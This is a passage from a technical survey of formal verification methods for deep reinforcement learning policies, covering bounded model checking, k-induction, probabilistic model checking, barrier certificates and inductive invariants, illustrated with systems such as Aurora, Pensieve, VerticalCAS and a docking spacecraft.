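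Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, deal with this by proving a limit on the prediction error. If f is the true dynamics and N the learned network, they prove that no component of N(x) differs from f(x) by more than ε anywhere in a chosen region. The environment model then becomes

x′ = N(x) + d, with every component of d between −ε and ε.

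As in the tank, d is a free variable with known limits. The true next state is always among those the model allows, so proofs about the model also hold for the original system.

To prove the limit, Mathiesen and colleagues divide the region into boxes. In each box they replace f with a linear approximation plus a bound on how far f can deviate from it. They then use Marabou 2.0 to search for a point where the error could exceed ε. If Marabou finds one, they calculate the actual error there. If that error is within ε, the linear approximation was too crude, so they split the box and try again. Once Marabou returns UNSAT for every box, the limit holds throughout the region. They report success on systems with up to seven dimensions.

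This requires the formula for f, or at least linear functions known to bound it. It can replace awkward equations with a ReLU network, but it cannot certify a model when only data is available. Using the learned model in an unrolled query would also add a second network's ReLUs at every time step.

A guarantee based only on data is usually statistical. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) presents ReCORS, which learns the dynamics and uses conformal prediction to put an interval around each prediction. Conformal prediction measures a model's errors on data not used to train it and chooses an interval wide enough to contain a new outcome with a set probability. ReCORS then computes which states the system could reach within these intervals. This guarantees, with confidence 1 − α, that the system stays safe over a fixed number of steps, where the user picks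 α. Conformal prediction normally requires that new data resemble the data used to measure the errors. The intervals would therefore be unreliable in the dry month too, because they would reflect only the inflows in the records.

### Environments with several possible responses

Many environments are random, but a verification query cannot express probabilities. The usual solution is nondeterministic choice, in which T allows every possible response regardless of its likelihood, as with the inflow d in the tank. An UNSAT answer then covers even very unlikely sequences of responses, but a SAT answer may describe a run that would almost never happen.

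This requires a limit on what can occur. If the inflow followed a normal distribution, arbitrarily large values would be possible, though extremely rare, and no level would be safe. The designer would have to choose a cut-off, and the proof would hold only while the inflow stayed within it.

In 2020, Akintunde and colleagues used nondeterministic choice to model a pilot. Their system, VerticalCAS, advises the pilot once a second on how to avoid another aircraft. After the advice "do not descend", the pilot may choose any acceleration from g/4 to g/3. Akintunde and colleagues reduced this range to three values, g/4, 7g/24 and g/3. Each state then has three successors, so there are 3ᵏ possible runs after k steps, or 729 after six.

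In one set of encounters, the aircraft started 129 to 133 feet above the other and was descending towards it. With an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, it never came within 100 feet vertically during the six steps. This result relies on an under-approximation of what pilots can do, so it does not cover a pilot who accelerates at g/3.5. With a descent of 22.5 feet per second, the tool found a run that crossed the 100-foot limit at the third step. The pilot in that run accelerates at g/4 every second, which the original range allows, so the reduction to three values did not cause the violation.

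For a safety property like this one, the acceleration could be a variable a with g/4 ≤ a ≤ g/3. The aircraft's next altitude and climb rate depend linearly on a, so a single query could cover the whole range. Akintunde and colleagues use a finite list because their method also handles properties that combine "on some run" with "on every run", and it encodes "every" by adding separate constraints for each successor.

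### Stochastic policies

The policy itself may also pick its actions at random. According to Eliyahu and colleagues, randomness helps the agent explore during training and can later keep an imperfect policy from getting stuck.

Nondeterministic choice is little help here. These policies usually compute their probabilities with the softmax function, which turns the network's output scores, called logits, into positive numbers that add up to 1, so every action has some chance of being picked. If T allowed every action with nonzero probability, the solver could choose any action regardless of the policy.

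Eliyahu and colleagues instead made their versions of Pensieve and DeepRM always take the top-scoring action. This is easy to encode because softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the query only has to require that the chosen action's score is at least as high as every other. But the verified policy behaves differently from the random one. If a policy picks a safe action with probability 0.6 and a dangerous one with probability 0.4, the modified version always picks the safe action, so a proof about it doesn't cover the dangerous one. The modification can also create faults. If a policy repeats an unhelpful action with probability 0.6 at each step, the modified version repeats it forever, while the random one repeats it ten times in a row with a probability of only about 0.006.

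Probabilistic model checking keeps the probabilities and calculates how likely a failure is. For a policy that picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s), let Fₙ(s) be the probability of reaching a failure state within n steps. If s is itself a failure state, Fₙ(s) = 1. If it is not, F₀(s) = 0 and

Fₙ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Fₙ₋₁(s′ₐ),

where s′ₐ is the state that follows action a. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) takes this approach by building the Markov chain that a given policy produces, meaning the states it can visit and the probability of each transition between them.

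When a policy takes real-valued inputs, there may be infinitely many states to consider. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) therefore group similar states into regions and calculate a range for each action's probability within a region. They use mixed-integer programming to find the lowest and highest value of each logit, then convert these to probabilities. Suppose there are only two actions, A with a logit between 1 and 2, and B with a logit between 0 and 1. The probability of A is then at most about 0.88, when the logits are 2 and 0, and at least 0.5, when both are 1. The true range may be narrower, because the region might not contain a state that produces either pair of logits.

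The calculation of Fₙ uses the worst-case probabilities in each range, so the result is an upper bound on the true probability of failure. This bound rises quickly when the ranges are wide. If an action that causes failure has a probability between 0.01 and 0.05 at every step, the bound after ten steps is about 0.40, even if the true value is 0.10. Bacci and Parker therefore keep splitting a region until its ranges are narrow enough.

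Bacci and Parker tested the method on policies with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons each. In one task, the policy had to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. With rectangular regions, some of them merged to save time, the bound on the probability of failure was 0.63. With octagonal regions and the same merging, it was 0, so the policy never fails within 20 steps and the 0.63 came entirely from the approximation. In a cruise control task, the bounds for seven steps ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the shape and size of the regions. All are valid upper bounds, so the lowest is the most informative. For an inverted pendulum, whose physics is more strongly nonlinear, the bound was 0.057 over six steps. They note that they typically couldn't check more steps than these within three hours.

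## How the number of steps limits what can be proved

A bounded check covers only as many decisions as the solver can handle, and each further decision adds more work than the one before. In the worst case, a query with k copies of a policy that has n ReLUs requires the solver to check 2ᵏⁿ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Aurora's network has 48 ReLUs, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ combinations for one decision and about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ for eight. No computer could check the combinations for eight decisions one by one, yet whiRL answered a query of that size within hours. Marabou must have ruled out almost all of them in large groups, mostly using bounds.

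### How bounds settle ReLUs

Before splitting on a ReLU, the solver computes a range for the ReLU's input, which is a weighted sum. It may need to split only if that range includes both positive and negative values.

The toy network shows how these ranges change over several steps. Its first hidden layer takes inputs a and b and computes ReLU(a + 2b + 1) and ReLU(−5a + b + 2). Suppose both inputs start between 0.8 and 1, and each can change by up to 1/2 per step but always stays between −1 and 1.

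| Copy | Range of a and b | a + 2b + 1 | −5a + b + 2 | Undecided ReLUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 3.4 to 4 | −2.2 to −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 to 1 | 1.9 to 4 | −2.7 to 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.2 to 1 | 0.4 to 4 | −3.2 to 4 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.7 to 1 | −1.1 to 4 | −3.7 to 6.5 | 2 |

Over four copies, the bounds settle four of these eight ReLUs, which reduces the combinations from 256 to 16. But they settle both ReLUs in the first copy and neither in the fourth, so the later steps take more computation than the early ones.

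The ranges widen for two reasons. The environment can move the inputs further as time passes, so the later copies must cover more situations. The ranges also don't record how quantities depend on each other. In the water tank, for example, ranges alone allowed a level of 1.2 in the fourth state, although the true maximum was 0.9. Splitting restores these dependencies, but it is also the slow part of the verification.

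Some queries avoid most of this widening. When whiRL searches for a cycle without a good state, all k states must meet the same description, such as "latency is close to its minimum", so the last copy of the network starts from the same ranges as the first. Each copy still adds its own undecided ReLUs, so the number of combinations keeps growing.

### Running times for Aurora and Pensieve

Eliyahu and colleagues ran their experiments on a single thread of a 2.5 GHz processor. Their slowest query was whether Aurora could go round a cycle under heavy packet loss without ever lowering its rate:

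| k | ReLUs in the query | Running time | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| up to 3 | up to 144 | seconds | no violation |
| 4 to 6 | 192 to 288 | minutes | no violation |
| 7 and 8 | 336 and 384 | hours | no violation |
| 9 and 10 | 432 and 480 | over 24 hours | none |

The running times are reported only by unit, with "seconds" at k = 3 and "hours" at k = 8. If these mean ten seconds and three hours, the running time grew about a thousandfold in five steps, or fourfold per step. That is far below the worst case, in which each step multiplies the work by 2⁴⁸, but it is still exponential. At that rate, a computer ten times as fast would reach only one or two steps further in the same time.

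These times depend on more than the number of ReLUs. Another Aurora query, about getting stuck at one rate under excellent conditions, also had 480 ReLUs at k = 10 but took seconds. The difference probably comes from how freely the inputs can vary. That query fixes the ratio of packets sent to packets received at 1 and keeps the latency statistics within narrow ranges, so the bounds can determine whether most ReLUs are active or inactive. In the heavy-loss query, the ratio can take any value from 2 upwards and can change from one observation to the next.

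Amir and colleagues later checked the heavy-loss property at k = 5 without requiring a cycle, as part of a k-induction proof. The query took about 4.5 hours on a newer machine with six cores, whereas the cycle query with the same k had taken minutes. Every state of Aurora is an initial state, so the formulas differ only in the cycle condition. That condition forces the history to repeat, so the solver has to choose only four observations instead of fourteen.

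Pensieve's network is eight times the size of Aurora's, but its queries took from a few seconds at k = 2 to about an hour at k = 8. The starting point may have helped, because the video player has downloaded only one chunk when the run begins and the rest of its history consists of zeros.

These horizons are short relative to what the systems do. For Aurora, k = 8 rules out cycles of up to seven different states. The policy's input covers its last ten rate choices, so whiRL could not check a cycle as long as that history. In Pensieve, each chunk lasts four seconds and the first needs no decision, so k decisions correspond to a video of 4(k + 1) seconds. The longest video that Eliyahu and colleagues checked therefore lasts 36 seconds. A ten-minute video would need k = 149 and a query with more than 57,000 neurons. Amir and colleagues write that whiRL, their own earlier tool, could prove practically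 significant properties only under very strong assumptions, such as that every run ends after very few steps.

### Making the query easier

The shared inputs of a sliding window already remove much of the search. Amir and colleagues combine the window's equalities with bound tightening, which narrows the range of each variable before and during the search. Both techniques help because more ReLUs become fixed as active or inactive and the solver can reject a bad choice sooner, but neither reduces the number of ReLUs in the query.

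Amir and colleagues also let the user drop input fields that seem irrelevant to the property, a technique they call input abstraction. Consider a policy with inputs a and c whose output is ReLU(3a + c) − 1, where c lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the output must be positive whenever a is at least 1. The lowest possible output is ReLU(3 − 1) − 1 = 1, so the requirement holds for every c in that range. The user therefore does not have to model how c changes from step to step.

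In the abstract system, each state stands for all the real states that have the same values in the remaining fields. One abstract state can follow another if at least one pair of the real states they stand for allows it. The abstract system is therefore an over-approximation, so a counterexample may be spurious. For example, suppose the policy's output must be positive whenever a is at least 0.5. The solver can choose c = −1 and get an output of −0.5, but if c never falls below 0 when the real system runs, the requirement holds. whiRL 2.0 returns to the original query when the abstract one gives a spurious counterexample, so a poor choice of fields makes verification slower but does not produce a wrong answer.

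Abstraction saves time when the proof does not need the constraints it drops. However, it does not shorten the unrolled network, and letting a field take any value may leave more ReLUs undecided. Amir and colleagues value abstraction at least as much for what it reveals about a policy. For instance, if a property of Aurora held whatever the five oldest observations were, the policy's behaviour in that respect would depend only on the five newest.

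Another option is to divide the query among several processors. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest this for the slow Aurora query but give no measurements. With the fourfold growth per step estimated above, 64 processors working at perfect efficiency would allow only three more steps.

Dividing the range of an input can do better than that, because a narrower range can also determine whether a ReLU is active. In the second copy of the toy network, a lies between 0.3 and 1 and the second ReLU is undecided. If one processor takes only the runs in which a is at least 0.6, then −5a + b + 2 is never above 0, and that processor has one fewer ReLU to split. Sidrane and colleagues tried input splitting in preliminary experiments with OVERT and got tighter results, but left the effect on running time to later work. Splitting every input soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. If each input's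 range is halved, the pendulum's two inputs give four pieces and Aurora's thirty give more than a billion.

### Unrolled queries and step-by-step sets

The verifier can also keep queries small by analysing one step at a time. It computes a set that contains every state the system can reach after the first step, then uses that set as the starting point for the second step, and so on. Each query contains only one copy of the policy, and the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of steps.

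The disadvantage is that the verifier has to describe each set by a simple shape, often a box with one range per variable, and the box usually contains states that the system cannot reach. The next step starts from those states too, so the error builds up. This is called the wrapping effect, and it occurs even without a neural network. Suppose the state is a point (x, y) that starts in the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and each step rotates it by 45 degrees about the origin. The point never gets further than √2 ≈ 1.41 from the origin. After the first step, the rotated square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it reaches from −1.41 to 1.41 in each direction. The second step rotates that whole box, and the smallest upright box around the result reaches from −2 to 2. After ten steps the computed range is −32 to 32, and after 25 steps it is nearly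 −5,800 to 5,800.

Unrolling avoids this error because the query keeps the exact relation between the first state and the last. In OVERT, Sidrane and colleagues compared the two approaches and combined them in a hybrid method. The method computes one-step boxes at most steps, but at chosen steps it unrolls the system back to the previous chosen step and finds the lowest and highest possible value of each state variable. These values form a tighter box, which becomes the new starting point.

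On the pendulum, one-step boxes were too loose to show that the angle stays above about −12 degrees for 25 steps. The hybrid method proved this using unrolled queries at steps 10, 20 and 25. For a policy with two hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, the one-step boxes took less than 4 minutes and the hybrid method just under 12. The two methods' bounds differed much less in a cruise control task, where a car had to keep a safe distance for 55 steps. Sidrane and colleagues attribute this to the system's dynamics, so the precision lost by working one step at a time depends on the task.

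They also tried fully unrolled queries that only ask whether the system can reach an unsafe state, as whiRL's do. One-step boxes still supplied the ranges on which OVERT builds its bounds for the physics, but they did not replace the links between steps. The table shows the times for a pendulum and for two policies that control TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside:

| System | Hidden layers | Steps | ReLUs over all steps | Hybrid sets | Unrolled query |
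| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 2 of 25 | 25 | 1,250 | 99 seconds | 77 seconds |
| TORA, small policy | 3 of 25 | 15 | 1,125 | 232 seconds | 79 seconds |
| TORA, large policy | 3 of 100 | 15 | 4,500 | over 18 hours | under 9 minutes |

The unrolled query was faster every time, even though it covered more steps at once. To compute a box, the solver has to find the exact minimum and maximum of every state variable, whereas to answer a yes-or-no query it only has to find one violation or prove that none exists. Sidrane and colleagues therefore recommend the unrolled query unless the sets themselves are useful. Computing the sets once can answer several questions. In a car-parking task, for example, the sets showed both that the policy could not be relied on to reach its goal within ten steps and that it would miss the goal from every starting point considered.

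For comparison, Sidrane and colleagues ran NNV, a tool that computes reachable sets step by step. On the pendulum it finished in 483 seconds, but its sets were too loose to prove the property. On the small TORA policy it did not finish within 12 hours. Undecided ReLUs kept splitting the sets, and by step 8 it was tracking nearly 2 million of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NNV, because it was built for continuous-time systems and they had to add support for discrete steps themselves.

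OVERT handled 4,500 ReLUs in minutes, while whiRL could not finish a query with 432 in a day. The hardware and solvers differ, since OVERT used a commercial mixed-integer solver on 28 cores, but the tasks differ even more. The TORA runs start in a box only 0.1 wide in each of four variables, and the physics determines almost everything after that. Aurora may start in any state that fits the description of heavy loss, and the network traffic can respond differently at every step. A horizon of 15 or 25 steps for a physical system with a precise starting point is therefore a poor guide to how many steps can be verified for a policy in an unpredictable environment.

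### Verifiers in the 2025 competition

Network verifiers have become much faster since whiRL's experiments. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools have converged on the same design. These tools compute linear upper and lower bounds through the network on a graphics processor, which handles many neurons at once. If the bounds are too loose to settle the query, the tool splits a ReLU or an input range into two cases and computes new bounds for each. This search is called branch and bound. The winner, α,β-CROWN, works this way. The benchmarks include an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Marabou was not among the seven ranked tools.

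Being able to verify large networks in such a competition does not imply being able to verify many steps. An image benchmark usually concerns small changes to one known picture, so the ranges of possible values start out narrow and many neurons are already known to be active or inactive. The competition also considers what its participants call open-loop verification, in which the network's output does not affect its next input. Its benchmark most similar to Pensieve is a set of six networks that choose video resolutions. The queries check the size of the networks' prediction errors and whether a larger input produces a larger output, but do not track the video player from one chunk to the next.

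The competition's file format makes multi-step queries awkward because it has limited support for conditions that relate inputs to outputs. One benchmark, based on an aircraft taxiing controller, works around this with added connections that copy the network's inputs to its output layer. The same kind of rewiring would work for some unrolled queries. Aurora's k copies could become one network that takes all k + 9 observations as input and returns k actions, with the sliding window built into the connections. The 2025 tools could then try the query that stopped whiRL at k = 9. Kaulen and colleagues describe no benchmark of this kind, however, so the competition results don't show how many steps a modern verifier would add.

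The competition's control benchmarks don't specify a number of steps. They instead check certificates, which are functions that support a safety or stability argument for the whole system. A certificate that passes a check of single transitions covers runs of any length. One benchmark, cersyve, covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Each network combines the policy, the dynamics, the safety constraints and a learned certificate that marks some states as safe. The verifier has to show that, throughout a bounded region, every marked state meets the constraints and leads to another marked state. A second benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, asks whether a controller stabilises a drone that moves in two dimensions. The benchmark has only 275 parameters and six inputs, and it models the drone's dynamics with a small ReLU network trained to imitate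 the real equations. The α,β-CROWN team reports that a new technique for discarding parts of the search cut the running time on stability problems of this type by more than half.

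## k-induction: proofs for runs of any length

An UNSAT answer to a bounded query covers only the first k states of each run. The k-induction method can extend the result to runs of any length with one more query of similar size. *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, 2000) set out the method for digital circuits, where every variable is true or false. Amir and colleagues applied it to DRL policies in whiRL 2.0.

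### The base case and the induction step

A k-induction proof of a safety property needs an UNSAT answer to two queries:

- Base case: the solver looks for a run of k states that begins in an initial state and contains a bad state.
- Induction step: the solver looks for k consecutive safe states, starting anywhere, followed by a bad state.

The base case is the usual BMC query for safety. The induction step is a new query:

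∃ x₁, …, xₖ₊₁ : T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ, xₖ₊₁) ∧ ¬B(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(xₖ) ∧ B(xₖ₊₁)

It has no condition I(x₁), so the solver may begin in any state, even one that the system never reaches.

If both queries are UNSAT, no run reaches a bad state, because any run that did would make one of them SAT. Let m be the position of the first bad state in such a run. If m is at most k, the base case is SAT (assuming, as before, that every state has a successor). If m is greater than k, the k states just before position m are all safe and state m is bad, so the induction step is SAT. For example, if k = 3 and the first bad state is at position 50, then states 47, 48 and 49 are safe and state 50 is bad.

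Assuming that the earlier states are safe makes the step easier to prove. Sheeran and colleagues' first version of the method left out this assumption. They show the difference on a ring counter, a circuit that passes a single 1 around three bits. To prove that exactly one bit is 1 at any time, the first version needed runs of three transitions. With the assumption, one transition is enough, because every state with exactly one 1 leads to another such state.

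For k = 1, the method is ordinary induction, the kind of argument that showed the water tank's level always stays below 1. If the inductive step succeeds for some k, it also succeeds for every larger k, because any sequence of k + 1 safe states followed by a bad one ends with k safe states followed by a bad one.

### An example that needs k = 2

In a system with a single neuron, let the next state be x′ = ReLU(−x). The initial value of x is anywhere between 0 and 1, and the requirement is x ≤ 3. Every run from these starting values moves to 0 after the first state and stays there, so the requirement holds.

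The induction step nevertheless fails at k = 1. The solver can pick x₁ = −5, which meets the requirement, but the next state is 5, which violates it. No real run contains −5, but the query does not exclude it.

At k = 2, the solver has to find two safe states before the bad one. For x₃ to exceed 3, x₂ must be below −3. But x₂ is now the output of a ReLU, which is never negative, so the query is UNSAT. The base case is also UNSAT, because every run starts between 0 and 1 and its second state is 0. Together, the two results prove that x never exceeds 3.

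The extra state helped because requiring a state to have a predecessor rules out some states that can't occur in a real run. The solver can choose −5 as the first state, but it can't reach it from an earlier state in the sequence.

### An example that fails for every k

Now let the next state be x′ = 2·ReLU(x − 1), again starting between 0 and 1, with the requirement x ≤ 2.4. Every real run again goes to 0 and stays there. The trouble comes from states just above 2. The state 2 leads back to itself, but 2 + e leads to 2 + 2e, so the distance above 2 doubles at every step. The solver can always begin close enough to 2 to stay within the limit for k states:

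| k | Run that satisfies the induction step's query |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.4, 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.2, 2.4, 2.8 |
| 3 | 2.1, 2.2, 2.4, 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.05, 2.1, 2.2, 2.4, 2.8 |

For every k, the run from 2 + 0.4/2ᵏ⁻¹ has k safe states, the last exactly 2.4, and then breaks the limit. k-induction therefore cannot prove the requirement at any k, even though it is true. This makes the method incomplete, as Gurfinkel and Ivrii also point out in *K-Induction without Unrolling*. If the induction step returns SAT, the property may still be true, but this k is not enough to prove it, and perhaps no k is.

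### Forbidding repeated states

Plain k-induction can fail for every k, even on a safe system with only three states. Suppose a machine starts in "idle" and stays there. It also has a state "limbo", from which it can stay in limbo or move to "fault", but it can't get to limbo from idle. For any k, the solver can still find a path that stays in limbo for k states and then moves to fault, so the induction step fails.

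Sheeran and colleagues solve this by requiring all the states in the induction step to be different. The proof still covers every violation, because cutting the loops out of a run to a bad state leaves a shorter run to the same state. In the example, the step now succeeds at k = 2, since the only state that leads to limbo is limbo itself. In a system with N states, no run without repeats is longer than N, so the step succeeds by k = N. k-induction with this restriction is therefore complete for finite systems, meaning it eventually proves every true safety property.

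With real-valued states there is no such N. In the second one-neuron example, the state rises at every step of every run in the table, so no state repeats and the restriction excludes none of these runs. Encoding the restriction would also take a large formula, because it needs a condition for every pair of states. An induction step with k = 10 has 55 pairs, and for Aurora each condition is an "or" with 60 parts, since two states differ if at least one of their 30 numbers is larger or smaller.

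The remedy is to exclude unreachable states with a stronger condition. De Moura, Rueß and Sorea, in *Bounded Model Checking and Induction*, generate such conditions for infinite-state systems from failed k-induction proofs. A simple version is to remove the states that lead to a violation and try again. In the second example, only the safe states above 2.2 lead directly to a violation, so removing them lowers the limit to 2.2. Repeating this lowers the limit to 2.1, 2.05 and so on, but never to 2. A well-chosen invariant, the subject of the next section, completes the proof in one step.

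### Proving that good states recur

For Aurora, every state is an initial state, so a query about a single decision already settles any safety property. k-induction is useful there for liveness. Amir and colleagues use this query, in which G(x) again marks the good states:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ)

If the query is UNSAT, any k consecutive states in a run include a good one, so good states recur in every infinite run. The proof needs no base case because the query already covers runs from initial states. whiRL 2.0 proved two liveness properties of Aurora this way, with k = 2 and k = 5.

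An UNSAT answer proves both liveness and a deadline, because it shows that the system never goes k states without a good one. The query therefore cannot prove a property that holds without a fixed deadline. For example, the system x′ = ReLU(x − 1) starts between 0 and 1, and its only good state is 0. Every real run reaches 0 by its second state and stays there. But the solver may start at x = k and pass through k positive states, so the query is SAT for every k. If the designer can justify limiting x to at most 10, the query becomes UNSAT at k = 11. The input ranges in T can therefore determine whether any k gives a liveness proof.

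The liveness formula of Yang and colleagues forbids repeated states. That would be a mistake here, because a liveness violation may consist entirely of a loop, although a safety violation never needs one.

### Alternating between refutation and proof

The user does not know in advance whether a property holds, so whiRL 2.0 alternates between trying to refute it and trying to prove it. Amir and colleagues start at k = 1. At each k, whiRL 2.0 first runs the BMC query. If that is SAT, it has found a violation and stops. Otherwise it runs the k-induction query, and if that is UNSAT, it has a proof and stops. If it finds neither a violation nor a proof, it increases k by 1 and repeats, until it reaches a time limit.

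The water tank and the two one-neuron systems show the three possible outcomes:

| System | Requirement | BMC | Induction step | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water tank | x < 0.85 | UNSAT up to k = 3, SAT at k = 4 | SAT up to k = 3 | Refuted |
| x′ = ReLU(−x) | x ≤ 3 | UNSAT at k = 1 and 2 | SAT at k = 1, UNSAT at k = 2 | Proved |
| x′ = 2·ReLU(x − 1) | x ≤ 2.4 | UNSAT at every k | SAT at every k | Timed out |

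A timeout neither proves nor refutes the property, and the user cannot tell whether a slightly larger k would have worked or the loop would have run forever. If the counterexamples to the induction step all begin in states that the system plainly never reaches, a stronger condition is likely to help more than a longer time limit.

Starting at k = 1 ensures that the first violation found is as short as possible. Sheeran and colleagues considered this too slow for circuits that need a very large k, and devised a version that can start higher. For neural networks, the early rounds add relatively little time. If the time quadruples with each step, as it roughly did for Aurora's slowest query, all the earlier rounds together take about a third as long as the last one.

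The induction step can be much harder than a BMC query of similar size because it has no initial set to narrow the ranges. In the toy network from the previous section, a narrow starting range let bounds settle half of the first-layer ReLUs over four copies. An induction query must allow the inputs to start anywhere between −1 and 1, which leaves all the first-layer ReLUs undecided.

Gurfinkel and Ivrii observe that unrolling limits k-induction in practice to properties that need only a small k, such as 3 or 4. Their algorithm, which works on Boolean formulas, avoids unrolling. It decides whether a property passes the induction step at a given k using only one copy of the transition relation. If the property passes, the algorithm also returns a stronger condition that passes the step at k = 1. For the requirement x ≤ 3 in the first one-neuron example, −3 ≤ x ≤ 3 would be such a condition,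 since every x in that range leads to a value between 0 and 3.

### A spacecraft that approaches its target

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applies k-induction to a physical system. A DRL policy steers a small spacecraft towards another in two dimensions. It receives the spacecraft's position and velocity relative to the target and chooses the thrust in each direction. With a fixed time step, the standard approximation of the orbital motion makes the next state a linear function of the current state and the thrust, so T needs no further approximation.

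The goal was to prove that the spacecraft eventually docks. One way to prove such a claim is to find a quantity that keeps falling until the system reaches its goal. The distance to the target is the obvious choice, but the spacecraft may have to move away for a while before it can turn. Mandal and colleagues therefore checked a weaker property. Let p = |x| + |y| measure the distance and v = |vₓ| + |vᵧ| the speed, both in piecewise-linear form. After k steps, at least one of the two must have fallen by more than a small amount ε:

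p′ < p − ε or v′ < v − ε

If this holds for every state, possibly with a different k for each, the spacecraft must eventually move closer to its target. If p never decreased, v would have to keep falling by more than ε. With v starting at 0.4 and ε at 0.01, 40 such falls would make v negative, which is impossible for a speed.

The checks covered positions up to 25 metres from the target in each direction and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second. Mandal and colleagues divided this range into 25 subregions and ran Marabou on each with k = 1, then k = 2 and so on up to 20. When a subregion timed out, they split it further, and they ended with 71. The property held in all of them:

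| | Smallest | Median | Average | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Time per subregion | 0.02 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 194 seconds | 72 minutes |

The subregions near the target were the hardest. The policy has two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs, so a query with k = 12 contains 480 ReLUs across its 12 copies of the policy, as many as the Aurora query that whiRL could not finish in a day. The spacecraft queries were easier partly because nothing in the environment varies from step to step and because each query starts in a small region.

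Mandal and colleagues got these results only after retraining the network. The original had 256 neurons in each hidden layer, and for many regions Marabou found counterexamples at every k tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft started about half a metre from the target in each direction and moved steadily away, turning back only after many steps. Mandal and colleagues narrowed the layers, switched to ReLUs, and changed the reward to use the same distance measure as the property. They also removed the speed and the distance-dependent speed limit from the policy's inputs. The new policy flies almost directly to the target from the same starting point.

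The proof shows only that the distance must decrease at some point, which is also true of a spacecraft that approaches a little and then drifts away, so it does not establish docking. Mandal and colleagues state a second property that would rule this out: once the spacecraft is approaching, it gets closer by at least ε within some number of steps. They left the proof of this property to future work. The argument also needs the first property to hold wherever the spacecraft goes, but the checks cover only starting states within the chosen range. Their most complete results for this task came instead from certificates, the method used in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024).

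They had also tried polar coordinates, in which the distance is a single variable and the property is simpler. But the equations of motion became strongly nonlinear, and the bounds OVERT produced for them were too complex to use.

### k-inductive barrier certificates

More recent work applies k-induction to certificates. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that is low in every initial state and high in every unsafe one, and that never increases from one state to the next. Its value therefore stays low throughout a run, so the run never becomes unsafe. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the certificate rise by up to ε per step, as long as it is back at or below its starting value after k steps. Because of these rises, the certificate must exceed (k − 1)ε in every unsafe state.

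For example, with k = 3 and ε = 0.1, the first three states of a run may have certificate values of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, but the fourth must have a value of at most 0. The same argument applies from the fourth state, so the value never exceeds 0.2. Unsafe states all have values above 0.2, so the run never reaches one. For k = 1, the conditions are those of an ordinary barrier certificate.

Here the neural network is the certificate, not a policy. Training produces a candidate certificate, and an SMT solver searches the whole state space for a point that violates the certificate's conditions. Any such point is added to the training data for the next attempt. Wooding and colleagues do not need to know the system's full equations. They assume a list of terms that includes every term in the true equations, and calculate the unknown coefficients from measurements along a single trajectory. Their proofs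 therefore depend on a complete list and, in the version they present, noise-free measurements.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses a definition closer to the original form of k-induction. It requires the certificate to stay low throughout the first K states of a run, just as the base case of k-induction requires a safety property to hold in those states.

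## Invariants and certificates checked one step at a time

An inductive invariant is a condition on states that can prove a safety property for runs of any length without unrolling the policy. If Inv(x) is the condition, it has to meet three requirements:

1. Every initial state satisfies it, so I(x) implies Inv(x).
2. Every transition preserves it, so Inv(x) and T(x, x′) together imply Inv(x′).
3. No bad state satisfies it, so Inv(x) implies ¬B(x).

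A run then starts in a state that satisfies Inv and can never move to one that doesn't, so it never reaches a bad state. The solver checks each requirement by searching for an exception:

∃ x : I(x) ∧ ¬Inv(x)

∃ x, x′ : Inv(x) ∧ T(x, x′) ∧ ¬Inv(x′)

∃ x : Inv(x) ∧ B(x)

If all three queries are UNSAT, the property holds. The transition query contains one copy of the policy, which determines how x leads to x′. The other two usually contain none, but the bad-state query must contain one if a state counts as bad because of the action the policy takes there, as with Aurora. The horizon k does not appear in any of the queries.

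The system x′ = 2·ReLU(x − 1) from the previous section starts between 0 and 1 and has to stay at or below 2.4, which k-induction could not prove for any k. The invariant x ≤ 1 proves it. Every initial state is at most 1. If x ≤ 1, then x − 1 is not positive, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the next state is 0, which is also at most 1. No state that is at most 1 exceeds 2.4. The solver doesn't have to split the ReLU into cases, because it is inactive whenever x ≤ 1.

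Any limit c from 1 to 2 also gives an invariant, because if x is at most c, the next state is at most 2(c − 1), which is no larger than c. The requirement's own limit of 2.4 does not, because a state of 2.4 leads to 2.8. To prove the requirement, someone therefore has to find a condition stronger than the requirement itself.

### Why no method always finds an invariant

Every safe system has an inductive invariant, namely the set of states it can reach. That set contains the initial states and no bad states, and no transition leaves it. But describing it exactly may be as hard as the original problem.

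Amir and colleagues note that finding a useful invariant is undecidable in general. The reason is close to the undecidability result Akintunde and colleagues proved in 2020. An invariant exists exactly when the system is safe, so an algorithm that could always tell whether one exists would also decide safety, which no algorithm can do.

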